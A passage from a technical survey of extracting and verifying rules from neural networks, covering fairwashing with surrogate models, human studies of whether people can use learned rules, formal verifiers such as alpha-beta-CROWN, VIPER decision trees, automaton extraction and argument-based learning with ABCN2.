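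*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) repeated the 2019 experiments with more datasets and models. Its data included census income data and COMPAS records. The researchers built surrogates that were at least 50% less unfair than the models they imitated, with only slightly lower fidelity than ordinary surrogates. These experiments measured unequal outcomes, which can arise even if a model never uses the sensitive attribute. But a surrogate that removes the unequal outcomes also removes evidence that might have led someone to check whether the model uses that attribute.

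An overseer can check for fairwashing by measuring fidelity separately for each group. In the credit example, fidelity is 100% for the majority and 80% for the minority. With only 50 minority applicants, the 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the test needs many more minority applicants than a random sample would contain. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that any imperfect surrogate will fit some groups better than others, so a gap suggests fairwashing without proving it. According to its review of the research, no method can eliminate fairwashing in general.

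The same paper describes a similar risk with counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the input, such as "£2,000 more income", that would have changed the decision. One decision often has several such explanations, and whoever picks one can avoid any that mention a sensitive attribute. Overseers are therefore better off extracting their own rules than accepting a set from the company they oversee. If they can't, they should at least choose the test cases.

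### Should an interpretable model replace the network?

Rudin's case against explaining black boxes also applies to surrogates built in good faith. At 99% fidelity, the rules mispredict the model's decision in about 100 of every 10,000 cases, and they may give the wrong reasons for the rest. Using rules in place of the model to make the decisions avoids both problems.

In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), the argument depends on the stakes. Machine learning developed largely for low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. In a high-stakes decision, even one error may be too many. The paper questions whether such decisions ever need a black box. It recommends always trying to build an equally accurate interpretable model, and says most people never try. One of its examples is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental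 Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model.

Nobody can currently build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the most capable neural models. No readable set of rules can write software or translate a contract as well as a large language model. Even in narrower tasks, rules often depend on a neural network. Yang and colleagues, for example, needed a language model to judge whether each of their plain-language rules applied.

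This reply is strong for open-ended tasks but weak for many of the decisions that concern Rudin. A bank doesn't need a model that can write software to decide who gets a loan. It could use a language model to extract facts from the applicant's documents, then apply readable rules to those facts. The rules would then be the actual basis of the decision, although the language model could still get the facts wrong. Where no interpretable model performs nearly as well as a black box, people must choose between using a black box they only partly understand and not using AI for that purpose. Fidelity scores can inform that choice, but it also depends on how much harm an unexplained error would do.

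### Can people use learned rules?

Whether rules explain a network or replace it, they are useful only if people can apply them. In 1988, Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions with more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that under the ultra-strong criterion, the quality of an explanation is tested on people.

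In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran the first such test with 43 cognitive science students who knew the logic programming language Prolog. The students had to work out which pairs of invented substances react exothermically. The concept had the same structure as "grandparent", with four rules that each link two things through a third. Of the 22 students who first tried to find the rules from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw the rules that the ILP system Metagol had learned, their average rose to 5.24.

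Some of that gain may have come from practice, since these students took two similar tests. But the 21 students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33 on their only test, more than one standard deviation above 1.76. The experiment shows that people can apply a short, correct logic program to a problem they couldn't solve themselves. It didn't test people without training in logic, or rules that only approximate a network.

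In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues asked 78 students to answer questions about family relations defined by unnamed or invented predicates. Only 32 recognised the recursive definition of "ancestor", and they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave it the wrong name. The result suggests that names like inv1 make rules harder to understand, although the students who understood the rules best may just have been better at naming them.

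#### When explanations do harm

Correct rules can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players capture territories on three islands. The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling scores before training. Half learned from examples alone, and the other half also received text and pictures based on a program that an ILP system had learned.

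The explanations made no clear difference in positions that a player could win in one move. They helped in positions that took two moves to win (p = 0.028). The short rule for these positions was to make a move that gives the player two pairs and the opponent none, where a pair is two of the three cells needed to win, with the third still empty. In positions that took three moves, people did worse after receiving the explanations (p = 0.005). The program for these positions had seven rules when written out in full.

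Ai and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and easier to apply than the problem is to solve unaided. They estimate that the online participants could handle two rules and that a group of students could handle four. But they based these limits on the same participants' written answers, so the experiment doesn't test the limits independently. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already knew how to play.

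Most of the rule sets extracted from neural networks have more than four rules, and some have thousands. Teaching them in stages might make them easier to learn. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) found that people understood more when concepts came in order of increasing complexity, and that explaining one concept could help them learn the next.

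#### Who should write the explanation?

Experts translated the rules into plain language for the island game. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models to do this. An ILP system learned a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, which was to choose the test that rules out the most possibilities. The study compared 40 people who learned without explanations, 62 who received explanations from language models and 42 who received short explanations from experts. All three groups then took tests on circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

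The preregistered analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks. Only an exploratory analysis found a benefit. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first question, those with expert explanations outperformed those without explanations on circuits by 1.08 standard deviations. Another study would need to confirm such a large effect, because the subgroup was small and selected by a single question.

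The language models' explanations did not help even this subgroup. Yet three language models used as judges had rated such explanations above the handwritten templates from earlier studies, although two of the three had also written some of the explanations. An overseer therefore shouldn't treat a language model's high rating as evidence that people will understand a set of rules.

Shortening explanations may help people use them. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested explanations from logic programs on 99 people who learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Grouping details with the same effect, such as "water or mud" for a flower's habitat, raised accuracy by about 0.9 standard deviations over the full explanations, calculated from the reported test statistic. Removing irrelevant details alone had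 no significant effect on accuracy, but people who saw explanations with both changes answered faster than those who saw the full ones.

Such shortening can affect fidelity. Saribatur and colleagues count a detail as irrelevant if leaving it out doesn't change the result for any case in a chosen set. If all the flowers in the set have spiky leaves, the explanation can omit the spikes, but it may then give the wrong answer for a flower without them.

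#### Predicting a real network

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) comes closest to an overseer's situation. Its 340 participants predicted the outputs of small neural networks that classified wines and mushrooms. Some participants saw a decision tree with two or three levels of questions, and others saw a list of feature weights or a mixture of the two. The researchers chose the cases so that each surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of them.

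A person who followed the tree perfectly would therefore have been right 90% of the time. When participants could see the tree, they were right on 78.7% of mushrooms and 74.8% of wines. If their mistakes were unrelated to the surrogate's errors, they followed the tree correctly about 86% and 81% of the time. When they had to answer without seeing the tree, their accuracy fell to 63.9% on both tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. The participants had passed a comprehension check that excluded another 300 people, so the general public would probably do worse.

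Weights were better for some purposes. On wines, people who had learned from weights predicted 72.3% of the outputs without seeing them. When participants tried to change the network's output by altering one feature of a wine, those with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for those with rules. An overseer who wants to know what would change a decision may therefore need something other than a list of rules.

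Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how correct the explanations were. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify a curve, using a heatmap that was supposed to highlight the relevant part. The researchers shifted the highlighting so that it overlapped with the right part to different degrees:

| Overlap with the relevant part | Correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
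|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants' accuracy was 0.76 standard deviations lower at 70% overlap than with fully correct heatmaps, and 0.87 lower at 55%. The study was too small to show whether the drop at 85% was real. These thresholds may not carry over from heatmaps to rules. Even with fully correct heatmaps, most participants could not describe the pattern the AI was using, and some predicted well but described the wrong pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so asking users whether an explanation is helpful is a poor way to detect a wrong one.

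## Can an extracted rule be proved true of the network?

Tests on samples can't show that a rule has no exceptions, and neither can the opinions of the people who use it. That takes a proof. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes a rule about a network N in this form:

`φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x))`

Here φ is a condition on the input and ψ a condition on the output. The rule holds if every input that meets φ produces an output that meets ψ, so a single counterexample disproves it, however rare.

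Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a single unit:

`N(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)`

ReLU, a response curve common in modern networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Consider the rule "if x₁ is at least 0.8 and x₂ is at least 0.6, then N is at least 0.4". Under these conditions x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.4, so N is at least 0.4. The rule holds for all the infinitely many inputs it covers. It would fail without the condition on x₂, because N is 0 when x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.

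Random tests would expose that mistake quickly, because half of the inputs with x₁ of at least 0.8 are counterexamples. They could easily miss a smaller mistake. If the rule required x₂ to be at least 0.59 instead of 0.6, only about 0.06% of the inputs it covers would be counterexamples. An attempted proof would still fail immediately, because 0.8 + 0.59 − 1 is only 0.39.

### Consistent and exhaustive rule sets

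Wurm calls a set of rules consistent if some network could obey all of them. The rule "If x₁ is at least 0.9, then N is at most 0.3" contradicts the rule above, because no output can satisfy both when x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6. If the rules extracted from a network are inconsistent, at least one must be false of that network. An analyst can discover such an error without running the network. Consistency doesn't show that the rules are true, since they may describe some other network.

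A set of rules is exhaustive if it leaves at most one possible output for each input. The rule that the output is at least 0.4 isn't exhaustive, because it allows both 0.5 and 0.7. Wurm proves that a finite, consistent set of if-then or M-of-N rules can be exhaustive for a ReLU network only if the network gives the same output for every input. Otherwise, the output varies within some region of inputs small enough that each rule's conditions hold either everywhere in the region or nowhere in it. The outputs within this region could be rearranged without breaking any rule, so the rules fit more than one network.

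This result depends on what a rule's conclusion may contain. In Wurm's framework, a conclusion can't refer to the input, so "If x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, then N equals x₁ + x₂ − 1" isn't a permitted rule, even though it describes the sloping part of the small network exactly. The result also doesn't apply to a classifier that outputs only a label, because a finite number of rules can describe where a ReLU network gives each label, although the list may be enormous.

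### How hard is the check?

Besides M-of-N rules, Wurm studies three types. Propositional rules set ranges for individual inputs, and oblique rules set limits on weighted sums of inputs. Under monotonicity rules, moving the inputs in a given direction never lowers a given output. For ReLU networks, checking any of the four types is co-NP-complete.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For a false rule, the proof describes a counterexample by listing which units it turns on and which conditions it meets. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly confirm that a matching input exists. A co-NP-complete problem is in co-NP and at least as hard as every other problem there. A method that checked all rules quickly would therefore solve all of those problems quickly, and nobody knows of such a method.

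The hardness proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true when it consists of clauses with three alternatives each. Wurm turns any such formula into a network:

1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1.
2. One unit computes 2x − 1 and another computes 1 − 2x, with both results limited to the range 0 to 1. A positive result from 2x − 1 counts as "true", and a positive result from 1 − 2x counts as "false".
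3. For each clause, a unit adds up the values of its three alternatives and limits the sum to 1.
4. The output unit adds up the clause units, subtracts one less than the number of clauses, and replaces a negative result with 0.

The output reaches 1 only if every clause unit is 1, which requires at least one true alternative in every clause. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when no assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. For example, the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)" is true if a is true and the other two variables are false. With inputs of 1, 0 and 0, both clause units are 1 and the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the rule fails.

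So even a one-line rule can be hard to check. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and every known method involves a search that can grow exponentially in the worst case. Wurm also proves hardness for networks of on-off units whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. But for if-then rules, the proof puts the hard formula in the rule's own conditions, so it shows little about how hard short rules are to check.

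Worst-case hardness doesn't imply that any particular rule is hard to check. For example, checking the rule about the two-input network took one line of arithmetic. Worst-case hardness also doesn't predict how often difficult cases occur among the networks people train, which has to be measured by experiment.

### Proofs of extracted rules in the 1990s

In the mid-1990s, Thrun used a method called validity interval analysis to verify extracted rules, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. Wurm writes that, to the author's knowledge, nobody had previously tried to verify extracted rules, but cites a review that describes Thrun's method, *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023).

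Thrun's method assumes that a rule is false and looks for a contradiction:

1. Give each input the range that the rule's conditions allow.
2. Give the output the range that the rule forbids.
3. Narrow the ranges of all units, working through the layers in both directions. This step uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum within given limits.
4. If any range becomes empty, no input can break the rule, and the proof is complete.

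For the two-input network, x₁ is between 0.8 and 1, x₂ is between 0.6 and 1, and the method assumes that N is below 0.4. Working forwards from the inputs gives an N between 0.4 and 1. No number is in both ranges, so the rule holds. Without the condition on x₂, the inputs allow any N from 0 to 1. Working backwards from the assumption that N is below 0.4 shows that x₂ must be below 0.6. This narrows the ranges but leaves none of them empty, so there is no proof.

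The method can fail to prove a correct rule because it analyses each layer separately and can miss a contradiction that involves several layers.

Thrun tested the method on a network with five hidden units that predicted the position of a robot arm, and so whether the arm would hit its table. The search started from single arm positions and widened the range of each joint angle as long as the analysis could still prove the rule. One rule stated that the arm is safe if the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3 degrees, whatever the angles of the other joints. This rule covered 17.1% of all positions. On average, 11 rules covered more than half of the positions, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%, because rules near the curved boundary between safe and unsafe positions had to be very specific.

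These proofs cover only the network, so a proved rule can still be wrong about the arm if the network wrongly predicts that a position is safe.

Thrun also suggested taking candidate rules from another source, such as a decision tree, and checking them afterwards. That would separate finding a rule from proving it, so an analyst could use a fast extraction method without having to trust it.

### How current verifiers work

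Programs that check such properties are now called neural network verifiers. A verifier takes a network and a description of what counts as a counterexample. Many verifiers first search for a counterexample by trying promising inputs. If they find none, they try to prove that none exists.

One approach relies on every ReLU unit being either on or off. Once a solver has fixed the state of every unit, linear programming can decide whether the rule holds for that combination. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so the solver has to use the ones it rules out to identify others it can skip. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, combines this kind of search with estimates of the network's possible outputs.

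Bound propagation calculates limits on the output without checking every combination. Intervals are the simplest limits, but they discard information about how units are related. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), where x is between −1 and 1, and the network outputs their difference. The output is always 0, but each unit can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so using intervals, we can only conclude that the output is between −1 and 1.

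Linear bound propagation expresses the limits as functions of the input. In this range, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below αx, for any α between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most:

`(x + 1)/2 − αx`

With α = 0, this only shows that the output is at most 1. With α = 0.5, it gives a limit of 0.5 for every x. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts such values to make the limits as tight as it can.

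To prove a still tighter limit, a verifier can split the problem into cases. If x is at most 0, both units output 0, and if x is at least 0, both output x, so their difference is 0 in either case. This procedure, called branch and bound, can answer questions that a single set of limits cannot. But each split can double the number of cases, so the running time can still grow exponentially.

Proving a monotonicity rule takes an extra step because the rule compares the network's outputs for two inputs. Wurm places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one network, twice the size of the original.

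### What size of network can they handle?

An annual competition tests verifiers on shared problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million in both years. These are some of them:

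| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Safety conditions hold in every state within stated limits |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | The label stays the same near a given sentence |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is appropriate in stated situations |
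| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Given ranges of inputs lead to a given range of outputs |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | Small changes to one or more pixels don't change the label |

α,β-CROWN came first in the main part of the 2026 competition. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

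The properties of the large image classifiers concern small changes to a single image, while a rule such as "approve if income exceeds £30,000" covers a huge range of inputs. The figure of 138 million parameters therefore doesn't mean that verifiers can prove an ordinary extracted rule about a network that large. The properties in the table that most resemble such rules, those for control tasks, ACAS Xu and the aircraft component, are for networks with fewer than 300,000 parameters.

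For the sentence classifier, the verifiers check only the small network that classifies lists of numbers, not the separate language model that turns each sentence into such a list. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses the next-token predictions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 itself, but only for tiny changes to the numbers that represent a particular text. It also relies on estimated bounds, which it doubles as a precaution. The doubled bounds produced no false guarantees in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but this doesn't prove that they always hold.

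Difficulty depends on more than size. For one of the benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties of six image classifiers. It failed to settle 5% of them overall, and between 1.3% and 14.3% for individual classifiers. Another benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify.

The verifiers can also contain errors. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic while the computer that runs it rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

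Many networks in rule-extraction studies are small enough for these tools. For example, ECLAIRE extracted rules from a telescope network that has fewer weights than a single ACAS Xu network. Those rules disagreed with the network on about a tenth of cases, so some would presumably fail verification. For each failure, a verifier could supply a counterexample, which an analyst could use to narrow the rule's conditions before trying again.

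### Carrying a proof from surrogate to network

It is often easier to prove a property of a surrogate than of the network it imitates. By itself, such a proof doesn't guarantee anything about the network. Suppose the surrogate g never outputs more than c − δ. The network N never outputs more than c if someone also proves that the two never differ by more than δ:

`g(x) ≤ c − δ and |N(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every x, so N(x) ≤ c for every x`

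For example, a network might set the speed of a delivery vehicle that must not exceed 50 km/h. Suppose an engineer proves that a surrogate never chooses more than 45 km/h. If the engineer also proves that the network and the surrogate never differ by more than 3 km/h, the network can't exceed 48. If the proved limit on the difference is 8 km/h, the network might choose 53. An average difference of 3 km/h wouldn't be enough either, because the difference could be much larger for a rare input.

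Labels such as "approve" and "refuse" have no such margin, so a proof about the surrogate applies to the network only if the two agree on every input that the property covers. Fidelity of 99.9% on a sample doesn't establish that agreement.

Proving a limit on the difference between a surrogate and the network means analysing the network itself, so for a single simple property it may be easier to verify the network directly. A surrogate is more useful when it can serve in several proofs, or when it simplifies a proof about how a controller and its surroundings affect each other over time. The LinearizeNN benchmark, which appeared in both competitions, checks such a limit for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak approximated the network with linear formulas, each for its own region of inputs. Verifiers must prove that, throughout each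 region, the network stays within a stated margin of that region's formula.

This benchmark keeps its inputs down to four by using another network to generate the images from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers for the surroundings. Any guarantee therefore covers only images that this generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

### Verifying a tree that replaces the network

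The need to transfer a proof disappears if the surrogate takes over the decisions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method for this called VIPER. It trains a decision tree to imitate a network that controls something, such as a paddle in a video game:

1. The network plays the game, and VIPER records the situations it meets and the actions it takes.
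2. VIPER trains a tree on these examples, with more weight on situations where a wrong action would be costly.
3. The tree plays, and VIPER records what the network would have done in the situations that the tree reaches.
4. VIPER adds these examples to the others and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best one.

The weight is the difference between the rewards that the network predicts for its own action and for the worst action. Suppose these rewards are 10 and 9.9 points while the ball is far away, but 10 and 0 when the ball is about to pass the paddle. The weights are then 0.1 and 10, so a mistake at the last moment counts 100 times as much. Fidelity would count both mistakes equally. Bastani and colleagues prove with an example that a policy can match the network's actions more often than another policy does, yet earn a much lower reward.

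VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests on a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. To prove that the tree would never lose, it was enough to show that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. But a solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it.

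Adding one question to the tree fixed the problem, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. With either fix, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree would never lose. The original network didn't make the mistake the solver had found in the tree, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it made others, and the later proof applied only to the tree.

Proofs about a controller also depend on a model of its surroundings. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for the original Atari version of Pong, so they couldn't prove that a tree would never lose. They could only calculate how much a situation could change before the tree chose a different action. For a tree with 769 nodes, this took under three seconds per situation. On a separately trained network, Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds each for four situations and didn't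 finish the fifth within an hour. Verifiers have improved, so the gap may now be smaller.

The tree received a few numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, not the pixels on the screen. The tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes and earned 4% less reward than the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that trees of this size may be verifiable, but people can't work through them. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER doesn't find the best trade-off between size and performance.

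### Refining an automaton with counterexamples

A surrogate can help find a network's mistakes even when the network still makes the decisions. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this for networks that accept or reject strings of characters. It uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that builds an automaton from answers about whether particular strings are acceptable and whether the current automaton is correct.

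Running the network shows whether it accepts a particular string. Checking whether an automaton matches the network on every string is much harder, so Weiss and colleagues use an approximation. They group the network's internal states into a few clusters to get a rough automaton, which they compare with the one from L*. When the two disagree on a string, they run that string through the network to see which is wrong. L* uses the string to revise its automaton if that one is wrong, and they split a cluster if the rough one is. They repeat this until the two automata agree or time runs out.

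This method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven simple languages that researchers often use as tests. Extraction was harder for two networks trained on about 44,600 strings to check whether brackets match. Each counterexample allowed L* to build an automaton that handled one more level of nesting. After at most 400 seconds, the automata handled eight levels and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata reached only two or three levels.

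Agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either one matches the network on every string. But every counterexample comes from running the network, so it shows a real disagreement. One counterexample was a string with unmatched brackets that a network accepted despite making no mistakes on its training data.

Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such mistake in 400 seconds. The method never produced a useful automaton for this network. The last one it completed had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing, but that one string disproved the rule that the network accepts only strings with an @ sign.

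## How does argument-based machine learning use an expert's reasons?

When a network wrongly accepts the string "25.net", the error alone doesn't show what rule the network should have learned. Most people could explain that the string isn't an email address because it has no @ sign. Argument-based machine learning gives a learning algorithm explanations like this, each attached to a single example. In *Argument based machine learning*, Možina, Žabkar and Bratko (2007) describe it as combining learning from examples with ideas from the study of argumentation.

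The method relies on experts finding it easier to explain one case than to state general rules. Možina (2018), in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, gives the example of a doctor who would struggle to write down rules for diagnosing pneumonia but can easily say why a particular patient has it. That explanation can be incomplete. A high temperature may point to pneumonia only in some patients, but the doctor doesn't have to say which ones, because the algorithm looks for the missing conditions in the data.

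### What an argument requires of a rule

Mrs Brown, who received credit because she is rich, is one of three applicants in the example that Možina and colleagues use:

| Applicant | Credit | Hair | Rich | Pays regularly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Brown | Approved | Blond | Yes | No |
| Mr Grey | Refused | Grey | No | No |
| Miss White | Approved | Blond | No | Yes |

The simplest rule that fits all three is "approve if the applicant has blond hair", and nothing in the data would lead an ordinary rule learner to reject it. The bank manager's argument makes Mrs Brown an argumented example.

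Normally, a rule covers an example if the example meets all the rule's conditions. For a rule to cover an argumented example, its conditions must also include all the reasons in the expert's argument. The rule about blond hair therefore no longer covers Mrs Brown, but "approve if the applicant is rich" does. So does "approve if the applicant is rich and has blond hair", because the algorithm may add conditions to the expert's reasons. This lets it use the data to find exceptions that the manager didn't mention. If the bank had refused a rich applicant with unpaid debts, for example, the algorithm could add the condition "has no unpaid debts".

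The argument affects only how the algorithm explains Mrs Brown's case. Once a rule about wealth covers her, the algorithm still needs a rule for Miss White's approval, and "has blond hair" fits that case as well as "pays regularly" does. To keep hair colour out of the rules, the manager would have to explain Miss White's case too.

The doctoral thesis *Argument Based Machine Learning* (Možina, 2009) extends the definition in three ways. An expert can give several arguments for one example, and a rule then has to include the reasons from at least one of them. A reason can be vague, such as "age is high", and the algorithm then finds the threshold. An expert can also say that Miss White received credit despite not being rich, and the rule that covers her then can't use "not rich" as a condition.

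### From CN2 to ABCN2

The researchers built their method on CN2, a rule learner that Peter Clark and Tim Niblett published in 1989. CN2 learns the rules for one class, such as "approved", as follows:

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions, and try adding each possible condition.
2. Keep the best few candidates, typically five, and try adding another condition to each. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.
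3. Choose the best candidate that also passes a test of statistical significance.
4. Set aside the examples of the class that this rule covers, and return to step 1 for the rest.

It then does the same for the other classes. To compare candidates, the researchers estimated how often each would be right about new cases:

`quality = (p + m · p₀) / (p + n + m)`

Here p is the number of covered examples that belong to the class, n is the number that don't, and p₀ is the share of the class in the whole data set. The constant m, which they set to 2, makes the estimate more cautious for rules that cover few examples. If half of all applicants get credit, a rule that covers only one applicant, who was approved, has an estimated accuracy of 67%, while a rule that covers only 50 applicants, all approved, has 98%.

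ABCN2, the argument-based version of CN2, learns rules for the argumented examples first. For each one, the search starts from the expert's reasons instead of an empty rule, and adds only conditions that are true of that example. When the rules cover all the argumented examples, ordinary CN2 learns rules for the remaining examples.

Starting from the expert's reasons makes the search much smaller. With 64 attributes, a rule with two conditions could use any of 2,016 pairs of attributes. If the expert has named one of the attributes, only 63 pairs are left.

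### Choosing which cases to explain

Nobody has time to explain thousands of decisions, so the method looks for the cases where an explanation is most likely to help. Možina and colleagues call this procedure the refinement loop:

1. Learn rules from the examples and any arguments collected so far.
2. Split the training data at random, learn rules from 70% of it and test them on the other 30%. Do this ten times.
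3. Find the example that the rules misclassified most often, and ask the expert why it has the label it has.
4. Attach the expert's argument to the example and return to step 1. Stop when no example is misclassified.

The loop resembles active learning, in which an algorithm selects unlabelled examples for a person to label. In argument-based machine learning, the labels are already known, and the expert supplies the reasons for them.

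### Seven rounds on the welfare benefit

Možina and colleagues tested ABCN2 on the easier version of Bench-Capon's benefit data, in which ineligible claimants usually fail several of the six conditions. They trained it on 1,680 cases and tested it on the other 720. Bench-Capon was a co-author and knew the conditions, but the people who ran the learning did not.

Without any arguments, the algorithm found six rules. It refused a claimant if any of these was true:

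1. The claimant has more than £2,900 in capital.
2. The claimant is 59 or younger.
3. The claimant is absent from the United Kingdom.
4. The claimant is not the patient's spouse.
5. Contributions 2 and 4 are both missing.
6. The claimant is over 89.

These rules were 99% accurate, even though the last one has nothing to do with the benefit. They also left out the distance to the hospital, the claimant's sex and nine of the ten pairs of missing contributions that make someone ineligible. The refinement loop then changed the rules as follows:

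| Round | Argument for refusing the claimant | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Contributions 1, 4 and 5 are missing | Two more rules about contributions |
| 3 | The hospital is too far away for an in-patient | The rule about being over 89 disappears, and rules about in-patients and another pair of contributions appear |
| 4 to 6 | Three more arguments about missing contributions | A different rule about contributions |
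| 7 | The hospital is too close for an out-patient | A rule about out-patients appears, and the contribution rules change again |

The researchers report a total of seven argumented examples, but the rounds they describe account for only six. After the seventh round, the loop found no more misclassified training examples. The final set of 11 rules misclassified one of the 720 test cases.

### What the final rules get wrong

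The rules are much closer to the real conditions than the first six, but they still contain several mistakes. The capital limit is £2,900 instead of £3,000. The distance limit is 735 instead of 750, so at a distance of 740 the rules wrongly refuse in-patients' spouses and accept out-patients' spouses.

The contribution rules have larger gaps. They catch only two of the ten possible pairs of missing contributions, 2 with 3 and 2 with 4. The other three contribution rules each require three particular contributions to be missing. The one misclassified test case was an 84-year-old man who missed contributions 1 and 3 but met every other condition.

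One error in 720 makes these gaps look smaller than they are. Under the even odds used earlier to calculate the accuracy of incomplete models, about six of the 2,400 claimants fail only the contribution condition, so the test set would contain about two of them. The rules can be wrong about half of these people and still score 99.9%.

The expert's arguments may have caused part of this problem. In the first one, the expert named three missing contributions, although two would have been enough for a refusal. ABCN2 had to include all three reasons, and the final rules contain this combination. If the expert had named only two, the algorithm could have learned a correct rule. Možina reports that experts gave too many reasons in almost every application, and proposes checking whether each reason is necessary. The researchers had not yet tried this check.

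Adding the number of contributions paid as an attribute would also help, because a single condition on it would replace all ten pairs. Možina and colleagues suggest adding attributes of this kind because many legal decisions depend on several factors, none of which is necessary or sufficient alone.

#### The missing condition on sex

The final rules do not include the claimant's sex, so they would accept a 62-year-old man who met every other condition. He should be refused because of his age, but every man between 60 and 65 in the training data also failed another condition, so the algorithm could classify them all correctly without using sex. Možina and colleagues say that the learning systems "should not really be blamed" for this omission.

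ABCN2 could have learned the condition if someone had asked the expert about one of these men. If the expert had answered "he was refused because he is a man under 65", the algorithm would have had to produce a rule containing both reasons. But the loop selects only misclassified examples for the expert to explain, and these men were classified correctly. Možina acknowledges that the loop misses cases in which the model is right for unacceptable reasons, and had found no good way to select them. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that the rules are complete because the loop has no more examples to show the expert.

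### Learning from wrong decisions

Real benefit offices make mistakes. Možina and colleagues cite research suggesting that officials may decide more than 20% of cases wrongly. To test how well ABCN2 copes with errors, they replaced some of the labels in the training data with random ones and kept the test data correct. These are the average accuracies over ten runs:

| Share of labels replaced | CN2 | ABCN2 |
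|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
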